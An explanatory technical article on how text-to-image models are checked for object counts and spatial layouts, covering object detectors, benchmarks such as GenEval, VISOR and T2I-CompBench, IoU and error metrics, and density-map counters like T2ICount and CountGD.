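# Measuring whether text-to-image models obey object counts and layouts, and when detector-based rewards mislead

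## What does it mean for an image to obey a count or a layout?

A text-to-image model turns a written description, called the prompt, into an image. Many of these models, including Stable Diffusion, are diffusion models. Their developers add random noise to captioned images and train a neural network to predict that noise from the noisy image and its caption. To generate an image, the program starts with pure random noise. The network uses the prompt to estimate what noise to remove, and the program subtracts a small part of that estimate. Repeating this some tens of times produces an image. Flow models work similarly, but their network learns a direction of change, which the program follows in small steps from noise to image. Neither procedure includes a step that counts objects or measures their positions.

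A number called the seed fixes the starting noise. With the same prompt and settings, changing the seed changes the picture and can change how many objects appear in it. In *Enhancing Compositional Text-to-Image Generation with Reliable Random Seeds*, Li, Le and colleagues (2024) used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate 480 images for each of five seeds, with prompts asking for four objects of various kinds. The share of images with the right number ranged from 28.3% for the worst seed to 41.0% for the best. Seeds tend to place objects in particular areas of the frame. A seed that tends to produce a two-by-two grid leaves room for four objects, while one that crowds them into a corner often loses some. A single picture is therefore weak evidence about a model, so testers usually generate several per prompt.

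### Numbers, relations and boxes

"Seven apples" specifies a count, but the apples can be anywhere in the image and of any size. "A dog to the left of a car" specifies the relative position of two objects, but not their sizes or how far apart they are. A box layout adds coordinates to the words, for instance that the dog should fill the rectangle between 5% and 35% of the image's width and between 50% and 90% of its height. Some users draw these boxes by hand, and some systems use a language model to derive them from the prompt.

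An image can partly match a requested box, whereas it mostly either satisfies a spatial relation or doesn't. For example, a dog may fill most of its requested box but extend past one edge. Evaluators usually measure the fit by intersection over union, which is the area shared by the requested box and the box around the dog, divided by the total area the two boxes cover.

A prompt can also specify both a count and a layout. *Evaluating Numerical Reasoning in Text-to-Image Models* (Kajić, Wiles and colleagues, 2024) includes prompts such as "There are three cats above one manatee", which an image obeys only if both counts and the position are right.

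### Where people disagree about the right answer

It helps to know how well people count before judging whether a program counts correctly. Kajić and colleagues showed each generated image to five annotators, without the prompt, and asked how many of the named object they saw. All five gave the same answer in 77.5% of cases, and at least three agreed in 96.5%. Much of the remaining disagreement came from unclear cases rather than carelessness. For one picture of fried eggs, the answers were 4, 0, 4, 4 and 0, because some annotators regarded a fried egg as a dish and no longer as an egg. In the annotators' training material, the recommended answer for a picture with coconut halves was "3-4", because the halves might come from one coconut or two.

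Partly hidden objects cause trouble more often. *GENEVAL* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023), a test that uses an object detector to check images, asked its human annotators to count every object that was fully or partially visible. The labelling guidelines for PASCAL VOC 2011, a collection of photographs for training and testing detectors, are stricter. They tell annotators to skip an object when so little of it shows, less than 10–20%, that they cannot be sure what it is (reproduced in Hays, *Data Sets and Crowdsourcing*). A sliver of red skin behind a jug might be an apple or a tomato, and whether to count it as an apple depends on which instruction the annotator follows. Partly hidden objects are common in ordinary photographs. *The Open Images Dataset V4* (2018), which describes a collection with some 15 million boxes, reports that another object partly hides the labelled one in 66%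 of the training boxes.

Datasets also have conventions for reflections and pictures within pictures. PASCAL annotators label objects seen in a mirror but treat reflections on glass as obstructions. Under this rule, an apple in front of a mirror counts as two apples, while an apple in front of a shop window counts as one. PASCAL annotators also label an object on a poster if the poster is photorealistic, but ignore it if it is a cartoon. Open Images annotators box the cartoon too, but flag it as a depiction (5.45% of boxes carry this flag) so that users of the data can decide whether to include it. None of these choices is wrong, but they matter here because detectors are trained on datasets like these and are likely to learn the annotators' conventions.

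With positions, the ambiguity is in the language. Suppose the car in "a dog to the left of a car" faces the viewer. The car's own left side is then on the right of the image, so the dog could reasonably be on either side. Premsri and Kordjamshidi (2025), in *FoREST*, call the reading based on the observer's viewpoint relative and the one based on the car's own orientation intrinsic; an absolute reading uses compass directions. *Do Vision-Language Models Represent Space and How?* (2024) also includes the viewpoint of a person in the scene whom the speaker is addressing.

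Ghosh and colleagues told annotators to judge left and right as they appear to someone viewing the flat image. Even so, two annotators of the same image agreed on position only about 80% of the time, compared with 90% for counts.

Some prompts make clear that "left" and "right" mean the object's own sides, and a judge that always uses the viewer's sides will be wrong whenever the two differ. In *Can Text-to-Image Models Draw from the Right Frame of Reference?*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) give the example of a man facing the viewer with chopsticks "in his left hand", which should appear on the right of the picture. They wrote prompts that explicitly name the object's own side and examined cases where that side is the reverse of the viewer's. Of the images in which every object could be located, 74.1% had the target on the side the word would mean for a viewer, so a judge that uses only image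 coordinates would wrongly pass them.

### The parts of a test

Any published count or layout score comes from a set of prompts, a generator (the model under test), a judge (the program that examines the images) and a rule that turns the judge's output into a score. In GenEval's counting task, the prompts read "a photo of [NUMBER] [OBJECT]s", with numbers from two to four, and the generator produces four images per prompt. The judge is an object detector, which returns a labelled box for each object it finds. Under the rule, an image passes if the number of boxes for the named object equals the number in the prompt. The counting score is the share of images that pass.

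Such a score depends on the generator, but the other parts, including the prompts, can also change it a good deal. In the tests by Li and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 2.1 produced the right number of objects in 75.0% of images when the prompt specified two and in 16.7% when it specified six. A test that stops at four objects will therefore give the model a higher score than one that goes up to ten, as the prompts of Kajić and colleagues do.

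Studies also differ in who or what judges the images. Kajić and colleagues used people. Li and colleagues compared random seeds using CogVLM2, a model that answers questions about images, and asked it questions such as how many apples were in the picture.

The rule gets the least attention, but changing it can reverse a verdict even when the judge's findings stay the same. Outside its counting task, GenEval ignores extra objects, so a picture with three books and two laptops passes for the prompt "a photo of a book and a laptop". Gu and colleagues count an extra instance as an error whenever the prompt specified exactly one, so the same picture would fail under their rule.

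Rules for combining human answers have similar effects. Kajić and colleagues round fractions up and take the most frequent of the five answers. For one image generated from a prompt that specified one manatee, the annotators answered 1.5, 1.5, 1, 2 and 1. After rounding, the most frequent answer is 2, so the image fails, even though only one annotator wrote "2".

### Exact count accuracy and mean absolute error

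Two rules dominate the reporting of counts. Let $r_i$ be the number requested for image $i$, $c_i$ the number counted in it, and $N$ the number of images. Exact count accuracy is the share of images in which the two are equal. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average distance between them:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |c_i - r_i|$$

Higher is better for accuracy and lower is better for MAE. Consider two generators and three requests:

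| Requested | Generator A, counted | Generator B, counted |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 | 14 | 11 |
| Exact count accuracy | 33% | 0% |
| MAE | 1.67 | 1.00 |

Generator A gets the count right in one of three images, and its errors of 0, 1 and 4 give an MAE of 1.67. Generator B is off by one in every image, so its MAE is 1. A is the better choice for someone who needs exactly three candles on a cake, and B for someone who needs a flock of roughly ten birds. A single large miss can also dominate MAE, as it does for A, where four of the five surplus objects are in the ten-object image.

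The same reversal occurs in real results. Li and colleagues compared generating images from well-chosen seeds with retraining the model on images from random seeds. For Stable Diffusion 2.1, the chosen seeds gave higher accuracy (43.0% against 41.8%) but also a higher MAE (1.29 against 1.17), because their wrong counts were off by more, about 2.3 objects on average against 2.0.

MAE also needs counts that are accurate over the whole range. Kajić and colleagues let annotators write "10+" for anything above ten and stored the answer as 11. This doesn't affect exact count accuracy, because none of their prompts specified more than ten objects. But in an MAE computed from the same data, an image of forty apples would count as an error of one when the prompt specified ten.

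### From judge to reward

A judge's score becomes a reward when it is used to choose images, steer their generation or train a model. Suppose someone wants a picture of seven apples, generates sixteen candidates from different seeds, runs a counting program on each and keeps the one whose count is closest to seven. The reward here is the closeness of the program's count to seven. The seen reward is the score that the procedure could use, which in this case is that closeness for the picture kept. A held-out measure is a score that the procedure never used and that serves only to check the result, such as a count by a person who had no part in the selection. Reward hacking means raising the reward by exploiting the judge's errors without improving what the score is meant to measure. For example, if the program mistakes red balls for apples, the chosen picture may contain five apples and two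 balls, which the program counts as seven apples.

Picking the highest of many scores favours both real successes and errors that happen to raise the score. This is one reason rewards tend to be too high, even when nobody intends them to be.

A judge can also serve as a reward without being called one. Li and colleagues had CogVLM2 count the objects in 30,000 images from 100 candidate seeds, ranked the seeds by how often the count matched the prompt, and used the best ones to generate pictures and to produce training images. CogVLM2's counts were a reward in the sense used here because they were used to choose the seeds. The final tests used 30 kinds of object that were not in the search, which guards against seeds that suit only the objects searched. New prompts may not reveal the judge's own errors, though. A counting program that mistakes balls for apples may well mistake them for oranges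 too, and only a measure that wasn't used in the selection would catch the error.

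## How does an object detector check counts and positions?

Counting apples in a generated picture usually relies on an object detector, a neural network trained on photographs in which people have drawn and labelled boxes around objects. The detector returns boxes, each with a label and a confidence score between 0 and 1 that is higher the more strongly the region matches the label. A short program then has to work out the count from these boxes and decide whether the picture matches the prompt, and its settings can matter as much as the detector.

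### From boxes to a count

The program discards every box whose confidence is below a threshold and removes duplicate boxes. It then counts the remaining boxes labelled "apple" and compares the count with the number in the prompt.

Suppose the prompt asks for four apples and the picture does show four, one of them half hidden behind another. The detector might return six boxes labelled "apple". The three apples in full view have confidences of 0.98, 0.96 and 0.93, and the half-hidden one has 0.84. A fifth box, at 0.55, surrounds the hidden apple and the one in front of it together. A sixth, at 0.35, surrounds a tomato. If the program removes no duplicates, the verdict depends on the threshold:

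| Threshold | Boxes kept | Count | Verdict on "four apples" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | all of them | 6 | fail |
| 0.5 | all but the tomato | 5 | fail |
| 0.8 | one per apple | 4 | pass |
| 0.9 | the apples in full view | 3 | fail |

Only a threshold between 0.55 and 0.84 gives the right answer here, and another picture may need a different one. Testers also can't read a confidence as a probability, because boxes with a confidence of 0.84 may not be right 84% of the time, and two detectors can give the same apple very different confidences. Testers therefore usually try several thresholds and see which one produces counts that best match human counts.

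A higher threshold removes some duplicates, but a detector can also put two confident boxes around one apple. To find these, programs compute the intersection over union (IoU) of two boxes, the same measure that evaluators use for layouts:

$$\text{IoU}(A,B) = \frac{\text{area}(A \cap B)}{\text{area}(A \cup B)}$$

Two boxes of 100 by 100 pixels, one 50 pixels to the right of the other, share a strip of 50 by 100, or 5,000 pixels. Together they cover 10,000 + 10,000 − 5,000 = 15,000 pixels, because the shared strip counts only once. Their intersection over union (IoU) is the shared area divided by the total area covered, 5,000 / 15,000, or one third. IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes.

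The standard way to remove duplicates is non-maximum suppression. The program keeps the most confident box, deletes every other box with the same label whose IoU with it exceeds a limit, and repeats this with the most confident box remaining. In the example, it keeps both boxes and counts two apples if the limit is 0.5, but keeps only one if the limit is 0.3. Either count could be right, since the boxes might surround two overlapping apples or the same apple.

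Non-maximum suppression can also leave a box around a whole group. Three apples in a row, each filling a box of 100 by 100 pixels, fit exactly into a box of 300 by 100. The large box has an IoU of one third with each apple's box, so non-maximum suppression with a limit of 0.5 keeps it and the program counts four apples. Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Flow Models via Stochastic Generation and Rollover Budget Forcing*, found this kind of overcounting with the detector Grounding DINO. They refined its boxes with SAM, a model that traces the outlines of objects, then gave priority to smaller boxes and discarded larger ones that overlapped them heavily. Grounding DINO also returned boxes with different labels for one object, such as "toy" and "airplane" for a toy airplane, so they kept only the label with the highest confidence.

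### GenEval

Much of the present practice goes back to the GenEval test by Ghosh and colleagues. Counting is one of its six tasks, which have 553 prompts in all:

| Task | Prompts | Example | An image passes if the program finds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 80 | a photo of a bench | a bench |
| Two objects | 99 | a photo of a book and a laptop | both objects |
| Counting | 80 | a photo of four handbags | exactly four handbags |
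| Colours | 94 | a photo of a red bicycle | a bicycle, and red as its colour |
| Position | 100 | a photo of a couch below a potted plant | both objects, in the right relation |
| Attribute binding | 100 | a photo of a green cup and a yellow bowl | both objects, each in its own colour |

Each image scores 1 or 0. Ghosh and colleagues average the scores within each task and then average the six task scores, so counting makes up a sixth of the overall result. A model can therefore improve overall while getting worse at counting. Stable Diffusion XL scored higher than the older Stable Diffusion 2.1 overall (0.55 against 0.50) but lower on counting (0.39 against 0.44).

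The detector is Mask2Former, which returns a box and a mask (the pixels that belong to the object) for each object it finds. Its developers trained it on MS COCO, a collection of photographs with 80 labelled kinds of object, and GenEval takes its nouns from the same 80. Ghosh and colleagues renamed a few to avoid ambiguity, such as changing "mouse" to "computer mouse".

For most tasks, GenEval kept the detector's default confidence threshold of 0.3. In pictures with several objects of the same kind, Mask2Former returned too many low-confidence boxes, so GenEval compared thresholds against human answers and chose 0.9 for counting. It measured agreement by Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance. Perfect agreement gives a kappa of 1. If 98 of 100 images are right, a program that passes everything agrees with people 98% of the time, but its kappa is 0. Raising the threshold from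 0.3 to 0.9 increased kappa on counting from 0.37 to 0.65, while non-maximum suppression brought no improvement. To check that 0.9 didn't merely suit the images used to choose it, GenEval split the annotated images into five parts and tested on parts not used for choosing the threshold. Agreement there was about 82%.

A detector trained on COCO doesn't return colours, so GenEval adds a second model, CLIP, to classify them. CLIP converts images and texts into lists of numbers, called embeddings, that are similar when an image and a text match. The program crops the picture to the object's box, replaces the background with grey and compares the result with a phrase for each of ten colours, such as "a photo of a red bicycle". It then chooses the colour whose phrase is most similar. Cropping and masking both help. On attribute binding, kappa was 0.49 with them but 0.01 without them, when CLIP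 received the whole picture, including both objects and their colours.

For positions, the program compares the centres of the boxes. Let $(x_A, y_A)$ be the centre of object A's box, $w_A$ its width and $h_A$ its height, and likewise for B. Image coordinates start at the top left, so a smaller $y$ is higher up. Then:

$$x_A < x_B - c\,(w_A + w_B) \;\Rightarrow\; A \text{ is left of } B$$

$$y_A < y_B - c\,(h_A + h_B) \;\Rightarrow\; A \text{ is above } B$$

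The rules for "right of" and "below" mirror these. (The paper's inequality sign for "above" points the wrong way, evidently a misprint.) The constant $c$ sets a margin, because annotators didn't consider merged or heavily overlapping objects to be on one side of each other. Ghosh and colleagues found that $c = 0.1$ matched people's judgments best. If a dog's box is 120 pixels wide and a car's is 280, the dog's centre must be more than 40 pixels to the left of the car's centre. A dog in front of the car's left half can therefore count as "left of" the car.

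### How well GenEval agreed with people

Ghosh and colleagues tested their program on 1,200 images: 400 generated by Stable Diffusion 2.1, 400 generated by IF-XL, and 400 taken from LAION-5B, a large collection of images from the web. For each image, five annotators answered questions about the number, colour and position of the objects.

The baseline was CLIPScore, which measures the similarity between the CLIP embeddings of the whole prompt and the whole image. CLIPScore gives a number rather than a pass or fail, so for each task the researchers chose the cut-off that agreed best with the annotators. They also tried several versions of CLIP and used ViT-H/14, which had the highest overall agreement.

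| Task | GenEval and annotators | CLIPScore (ViT-H/14) and annotators | Two annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single object | 95.3% | 98.6% | 99.0% |
| Two objects | 79.9% | 82.8% | 87.2% |
| Counting | 82.3% | 73.4% | 90.1% |
| Colours | 80.8% | 82.7% | 85.4% |
| Position | 82.3% | 68.2% | 79.7% |
| Attribute binding | 79.9% | 73.2% | 85.3% |
| Overall | 83.4% | 79.8% | 87.8% |

On the 860 images for which all five annotators gave the same verdict, GenEval's agreement rose to 91% and CLIPScore's to 87%.

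The paper's text also reports a 22-point improvement over CLIPScore on counting. That figure matches the result for ViT-B/32, a smaller version of CLIP that agreed with annotators on 60.4% of counting images. The gain over the version chosen as the baseline is 9 points. On positions, ViT-B/32 did better than the baseline, reaching 79.0% agreement and reducing GenEval's lead from 14 points to 3. The detector outperformed both versions on both tasks, but the size of its lead depends heavily on which version is used for comparison.

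GenEval agrees with annotators about positions more often than two annotators agree with each other, probably in part because most of these images were wrong. On the full set of position prompts, GenEval passed 7% of images from Stable Diffusion 2.1, 13% from IF-XL and 3% of the retrieved pictures. When nearly all images are wrong, a checker can often agree with people by rejecting nearly all of them, even if it can't distinguish left from right.

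GenEval was also somewhat stricter than people. It gave Stable Diffusion 2.1 an overall score of 0.50 and IF-XL 0.61, while the human scores were 0.57 and 0.72. Both rankings put IF-XL first, so GenEval's scores are adequate for choosing between those two models, but reading 0.61 as the share of good images would underrate IF-XL. The researchers also chose their thresholds using images from 2023. Later work has questioned whether the scores still agree with human judgments on newer generators, a loss of agreement known as benchmark drift.

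### Other rules for "left of" and "above"

GenEval's margin refines a simpler rule from VISOR, a test of spatial relations introduced by Gokhale, Palangi and colleagues (2022) in *Benchmarking Spatial Reasoning Abilities of Text-to-Image Generative Models*. VISOR has 25,280 prompts, which combine every pair of the 80 COCO objects, in both orders, with left, right, above and below. Under VISOR's rule, A counts as left of B if A's centre is even one pixel to the left of B's.

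Gokhale and colleagues built VISOR because the scores then in use were barely affected by the direction given in a prompt. They computed CLIPScore twice for each image, once with its real prompt and once with the direction reversed, such as "right" in place of "left". On a scale from 0 to 1, the average difference was below 0.002 for every generator.

VISOR distinguishes missing objects from misplaced ones. Object accuracy is the share of images in which the detector finds both objects. The main score is the share in which it finds both in the correct positions. Dividing the main score by object accuracy gives the conditional score, which measures how often the positions are correct when both objects are found. DALL-E 2, the best generator in the study, had an object accuracy of 63.9%, a main score of 37.9% and a conditional score of 59.3%. GLIDE, the weakest, had an object accuracy of only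 3.4% but a conditional score of 59.1%.

Conditional scores ranged from 59% to 66% across all the generators, which is not far above chance. A generator that ignored the requested direction would still pass about half the time, because under the centre rule A nearly always counts as either left or right of B. Most of the difference in the main scores came from whether the objects were there at all.

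T2I-CompBench uses a stricter rule. Its extended version, *T2I-CompBench++* (Huang, Duan and colleagues, 2023), finds objects with the UniDet detector. For A to be left of B, A's centre must be further left, the horizontal distance between the centres must be larger than the vertical distance, and the IoU of the two boxes must be below 0.1. The benchmark also tests counts from one to eight and, unlike GenEval, gives partial credit for them.

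These rules can disagree about the same picture. Suppose a bird's centre is 150 pixels to the left of a car's and 300 pixels above it, and the bird's box is 80 pixels wide and the car's is 500. For "a bird to the left of a car", the image passes under VISOR's rule and under GenEval's, which requires a distance of more than 58 pixels. It fails under T2I-CompBench's rule because the bird is farther above the car than to the left of it.

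In other cases GenEval's rule is the strictest. Suppose a lamp 60 pixels wide and 300 high stands in front of a sofa 800 pixels wide and 300 high, with its centre 80 pixels to the left of the sofa's and 20 pixels above it. Most people would probably call this "in front of", not "to the left of". VISOR's rule still accepts it as "to the left of". T2I-CompBench's rule does too, because the sofa's box is so much larger than the lamp's that their IoU is only about 0.07. GenEval rejects it because its rule requires the centres to be more than 86 pixels apart horizontally.

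*Why Settle for Mid* (2025) criticises VISOR, T2I-CompBench and HRS-Benchmark for relying on object centres, which it says leads to errors in complex scenes. A centre poorly represents the position of a long or irregular object, and a small margin only partly corrects for this. Results from tests with different rules are hard to compare, even when the tests all call the task "spatial relations".

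### Free-text labels and box layouts

Mask2Former can return only the labels from its training data. If the prompt asks for a hedgehog, a COCO detector has no such label, so the program can at best report that it found none. Open-vocabulary detectors avoid this limit by taking an image and a text that names what to look for, then comparing regions of the image with the words. Grounding DINO and OWL-ViT, the detector in VISOR, both work this way.

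An open-vocabulary detector still needs a threshold. Gokhale and colleagues set OWL-ViT's to 0.1, far below the 0.9 that GenEval uses for counting. To see how much their results depended on the detector, they repeated the evaluation with DETR, which was trained on COCO. The results were similar, and the generators ranked in the same order. This supports the ranking but is weaker evidence about single images, because two detectors can disagree on those without changing the averages much.

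Chen, Ban and colleagues (2026) give a complete scoring rule for Grounding DINO in *IRIS*, where it was one of several rewards for training comparison models. The rule depends on the prompt:

- If the prompt contains a spatial relation, the score is $0.6\,S + 0.4\,E$. Here $E$ is the share of the named objects that the detector finds. $S$ is 1 if the direction is right and the objects are far enough apart, 0 if the direction is wrong, and otherwise the IoU of the two boxes.
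- If the prompt contains a number but no relation, the score is the share of the named kinds of object whose count is exactly right.
- For any other prompt, the score is the share of the named objects that the detector finds.

An image with a cup to the right of a book still scores 0.4 for "a cup to the left of a book", because both objects are present. The rule skips the counting step for any prompt with a relation, so it never checks the number of cats in the first section's prompt, which has three cats above one manatee. If two objects are in the right order but too close together, the formula as printed gives a higher score the more they overlap, which is hard to reconcile with the purpose of checking that one is beside the other.

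When the user specifies boxes, the program can directly measure how well the detected objects match them. It runs the detector with the requested labels, pairs each requested box with a detected box of the same label and computes the IoU of each pair. The mean IoU, or mIoU, is the average over all requested boxes, usually counting a requested object that the detector doesn't find as 0. Suppose a layout contains a dog, a car and a tree. The dog's IoU is 0.8, the car's is 0.33 because it is half a width too far to the right, and the tree's is 0 because it is missing. The mIoU is (0.8 + 0.33 + 0) / 3, or about 0.38. If the layout contains two dogs, the program must also decide which detected dog belongs to which requested box, usually by choosing the pairing with the highest total IoU.

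IoU penalises errors of size as well as position. An object in exactly the right place but at half the requested width and height covers a quarter of the target box, so its IoU is 0.25. That is lower than the misplaced car's IoU, though a person might well prefer the small object in the right place.

Data from *VIF-Bench* (2026), a test of image generation from several reference pictures, suggest that people's judgments of layouts do differ from IoU scores. The benchmark used Grounding DINO to find the objects in 168 images with layout instructions, then compared the IoU with human ratings. The correlation was 0.36, or 0.44 by rank order, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none. Two human raters correlated at about 0.75 on how well images followed the visual instructions, and GPT-5, OpenAI's general-purpose model, which can also read images, reached a similar level. The comparison isn't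 exact, because those instructions include more than box layouts. Still, a correlation of 0.36 is low enough that a small difference in IoU between two images is a poor guide to which one people would rate higher.

### Errors, and how they add up

A detector can count too few objects or too many. It often misses small or partly hidden objects because their confidence falls below the threshold. When several objects of the same kind overlap, it may merge them into one box, as Ghosh and colleagues observed, or return extra boxes around parts and groups. Their threshold of 0.9 removes many of the extra boxes but also causes the detector to miss more objects. They chose it using pictures from prompts for two to four objects, so it may not be the best value for ten.

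Image style is another source of error. Mask2Former was trained on photographs, and Ghosh and colleagues found it less accurate on clip art and other simple drawings. A generator that draws four clear cartoon apples may therefore score lower than one that produces four photorealistic apples, even though both obeyed the prompt.

The labels also limit what a program can check. GenEval can count the people in a picture but not their fingers, because COCO has no label for fingers. Colour checks can also go wrong when an object has holes, because the mask may include the background behind them, and CLIP may then return the wrong colour.

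Even a small detector error rate matters when the count must be exact. Suppose a picture contains exactly the $n$ objects that the prompt specifies, and the detector finds each one independently with probability $p$ and never adds a false box. The picture passes only if the detector finds all $n$ objects, which has probability $p^n$. With $p = 0.95$, a correct picture of two objects passes 90% of the time, and one of four objects passes 81% of the time. On prompts for ten objects, a perfect generator would score only about 60% ($0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$). Even with $p = 0.99$, it would score about 90%.

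Misses can also make wrong pictures pass. If the prompt asks for ten apples, a picture of eleven passes when the detector misses exactly one. With $p = 0.95$, this happens with probability $11 \times 0.05 \times 0.95^{10}$, or about 33%. Twelve apples would pass as ten about 10% of the time. Exact count accuracy at high numbers therefore mixes the generator's errors with the detector's, and a score of 50% could come from a generator that is right considerably more or less than half the time. Mean absolute error (MAE) is less affected. For correct pictures of ten apples, the detector would miss half an apple on average, so a perfect generator would have an MAE of 0.5.

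A detector's misses are unlikely to be independent. A cartoon style or a crowded pile lowers the confidence of many objects at once, so errors concentrate in certain pictures and leave others with none. At the same average detection rate, more than 60% of the correct ten-object pictures would then pass, but the failures would fall mostly on particular styles and arrangements. A generator that often produces those styles or arrangements would score lower on counting than it should.

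## How are large numbers of objects counted?

Missed objects already distort exact counts at ten, and the problem is much worse when a prompt asks for 60 blueberries. A detector that finds each berry with probability 0.95, independently of the others, finds all 60 in fewer than 5% of correct pictures. Even at 0.99, it misses at least one berry in about 45% of them. Berries in a real heap are also small and partly hidden, and they overlap so heavily that non-maximum suppression can delete the boxes of separate berries.

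Counting errors can be large in photographs of crowds. The test photographs in the ShanghaiTech dataset contain between 9 and 2,256 people each. For the more crowded part of the dataset, *CountGD++* (Amini-Naieni and Zisserman, 2025) reports an MAE of 394.9 people for the open-vocabulary detector Grounding DINO. CLIP-Count, which estimates a density map instead of boxes, had an MAE of 192.6.

### Density maps

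A density map is a grid of numbers laid over the image, and the estimated count is their sum. To prepare the training data, annotators put one dot on each object, which takes less work than drawing a box. A program then replaces each dot with a small bell-shaped blob, called a Gaussian kernel, whose values add up to 1. For example, a blueberry's blob might have 4/16 in the central cell, 2/16 in each of the four cells beside it and 1/16 in each of the four corner cells. Where blobs overlap, the program adds their values, so 60 dots always produce a map that sums to 60.

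A neural network learns to predict such maps from images. In the simplest version, its training loss is the difference between the predicted and the correct value, taken cell by cell. Given a new picture without dots, the network predicts a value $d_j$ for each cell $j$, and the count is

$$c = \sum_j d_j$$

This works in crowded pictures because the network doesn't have to separate one berry from the next. If it has learned that densely packed berries take up about four cells each, it can assign about 0.25 to every cell in the heap. Overestimates in one area can also cancel underestimates in another, so a correct sum doesn't guarantee that the map is correct in any given area. The sum is usually a fraction, such as 59.7.

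Many of these counters learn from FSC-147, a collection of 6,135 images of 147 kinds of object, with 7 to 3,731 objects per image. *YOLO-Count* (Zeng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how object size affects counts. The paper shrank FSC-147 images with at most 30 objects by up to four times and padded them to their original size, so that only the size of the objects changed. Three density-map counters (CLIP-Count, VLCounter and CounTX) returned higher counts when the objects were larger. FSC-147 has no images with fewer than seven objects, which may partly explain this weakness.

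Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the way the training maps are made. An annotator can put the dot anywhere on an object, and the width of the blob is arbitrary. Neither matters much for a blueberry, but if a dog fills half the picture, the blob covers only a small part of the animal, and the network has no consistent rule for the rest.

### T2ICount

Qian, Guo and colleagues (2025) built T2ICount, a density-map counter, from the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. They wanted it to count whichever object the text names. Earlier text-guided counters relied on CLIP's image encoder, which represents the picture as a whole and so is biased towards whatever is most numerous in it. An image generator has to relate words to particular regions, which is closer to what counting requires.

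The user supplies an image and an object name, such as "blueberry". CLIP's text encoder turns the name into an embedding, and another encoder compresses the image into the smaller grid that Stable Diffusion works on. The program then runs Stable Diffusion's denoising network once, at the lowest noise level. It takes the network's internal features, which describe the image at four resolutions, and ignores the noise estimate.

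Running the network once takes little compute, but Stable Diffusion normally links words to regions over many steps. After a single step, its attention maps, which record how strongly each region responds to a word, highlight foreground objects of every kind. Qian and colleagues added two components to correct this.

The first is the Hierarchical Semantic Correction Module, which works from coarse features to fine ones. At the coarser levels, it exchanges information between image and text, then measures how similar each location's features are to the text embedding. It multiplies the features by this similarity and adds the result to the next finer level, so regions that match the name gain weight. A small network then turns the finest features into the density map.

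The other component is a training loss for these similarity values. Dots mark the middle of an object but give no outline, so a pixel near the edge of an apple can have a density close to zero although it belongs to the apple. Earlier methods treated such pixels as background. T2ICount sorts locations into three groups:

- Locations where the correct density is above a threshold are positive, and the loss pushes their similarity towards 1.
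- Of the remaining locations, those where Stable Diffusion's attention is also low are negative, and the loss pushes their similarity down to 0 or below.
- All others are ambiguous, and the loss ignores them.

The total training loss is

$$L = L_{\text{reg}} + 0.01\,(2L_{\text{pos}} + L_{\text{neg}})$$

where $L_{\text{reg}}$ measures the error of the density map and the other two terms come from the positive and negative locations. Qian and colleagues trained on the 3,659 training images of FSC-147. They left both encoders unchanged and adjusted the denoising network at a tenth of the learning rate used for the new parts, to preserve what it had already learned.

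On FSC-147's 1,190 test images, which show kinds of object absent from the training images, T2ICount had an MAE of 11.76, compared with 15.88 for CounTX, the best of the earlier CLIP-based counters. T2ICount's root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error, was 97.86. An RMSE so far above the MAE suggests a few enormous errors. A miss of 3,000 objects on one image would by itself produce an RMSE of 87 but add only 2.5 to the MAE. The typical error on a picture of 60 blueberries may therefore be well below 11.76.

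FSC-147 is also a poor test of whether a counter uses the object's name. Its annotators labelled one kind of object per image, usually the most numerous, so a counter can do well by counting whatever is repeated most. Qian and colleagues therefore selected 196 images with at least two kinds of object and counted a rarer kind, which appeared 4.6 times per image on average, compared with 49.4 for the kind originally labelled. On this set, FSC-147-S, CLIP-Count had an MAE of 48.42, CounTX 31.30 and T2ICount 4.69.

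That is a large improvement, but a program that always answered zero would have an MAE of 4.6, the average count. The result shows that T2ICount largely avoids counting the wrong objects, but not that it can count a few of the right ones.

The two added components account for most of this improvement. Without them, the same diffusion features gave an MAE of 24.34 on FSC-147-S. Adding only the similarity loss reduced it to 9.59 but barely changed the error on the ordinary FSC-147 test set (14.66 to 14.55). A counter's score on FSC-147 is therefore a poor predictor of how it will handle a picture with both apples and tomatoes.

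### CountGD

*CountGD* (Amini-Naieni, Han and Zisserman, 2024) adapts the detector Grounding DINO, which selects the 900 locations in an image that best match the text and treats them as candidate objects. CountGD keeps Grounding DINO's image and text encoders unchanged and retrains the parts that relate image to text, again on FSC-147. During training, an algorithm pairs each dot with one candidate. The model is trained to place that candidate's centre near the dot and give it a high score, and to give unpaired candidates low scores.

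The program counts every candidate whose score exceeds 0.23. The result is always a whole number, and each counted object has a point that a person can check against the picture. If the program finds 900 objects, its limit, it cuts the image into pieces, counts the objects in each and combines the results.

CountGD also accepts boxes drawn around a few example objects. With three examples per image, its MAE on the FSC-147 test set falls to 5.74. However, the text-only errors are more relevant to checking generated images, because the checker usually has only the prompt. Counting models also sometimes count a butterfly or a pair of sunglasses twice because its two halves look alike, and CountGD can correct this only when it has example boxes.

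| | T2ICount | CountGD |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Stable Diffusion 1.5, a generator | Grounding DINO, a detector |
| Parts left unchanged | image compressor, CLIP text encoder | image encoder, text encoder |
| Training images for counting | FSC-147 | FSC-147 |
| Output | density map | scored points |
| Count | sum of the map, usually a fraction | number of points above a threshold |
| MAE, FSC-147 validation | 13.78 | 12.14 |
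| MAE, FSC-147 test | 11.76 | 14.76 (12.98 with corrected labels) |
| MAE, CARPK (car parks seen from drones) | 8.61 | 3.83 |

The errors in the table are for text prompts alone. On FSC-147, each model does better on one of the two sets, and the difference on the test set depends heavily on a few images. CountGD's improvement from 14.76 to 12.98 seems to come from a single picture, whose description Amini-Naieni and colleagues changed from "lego" to "yellow lego stud" because the annotators had counted the studs, not the bricks. On CARPK, CountGD has less than half of T2ICount's error, while plain Grounding DINO has an error of 29.72. Much of the failure on dense scenes disappears when a detector learns from images with many objects, so it isn't inherent in detection.

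CountGD also counted small numbers of objects well. On CountBench, a set of captioned images with two to ten objects, its MAE was 0.86, compared with 6.64 for CounTX.

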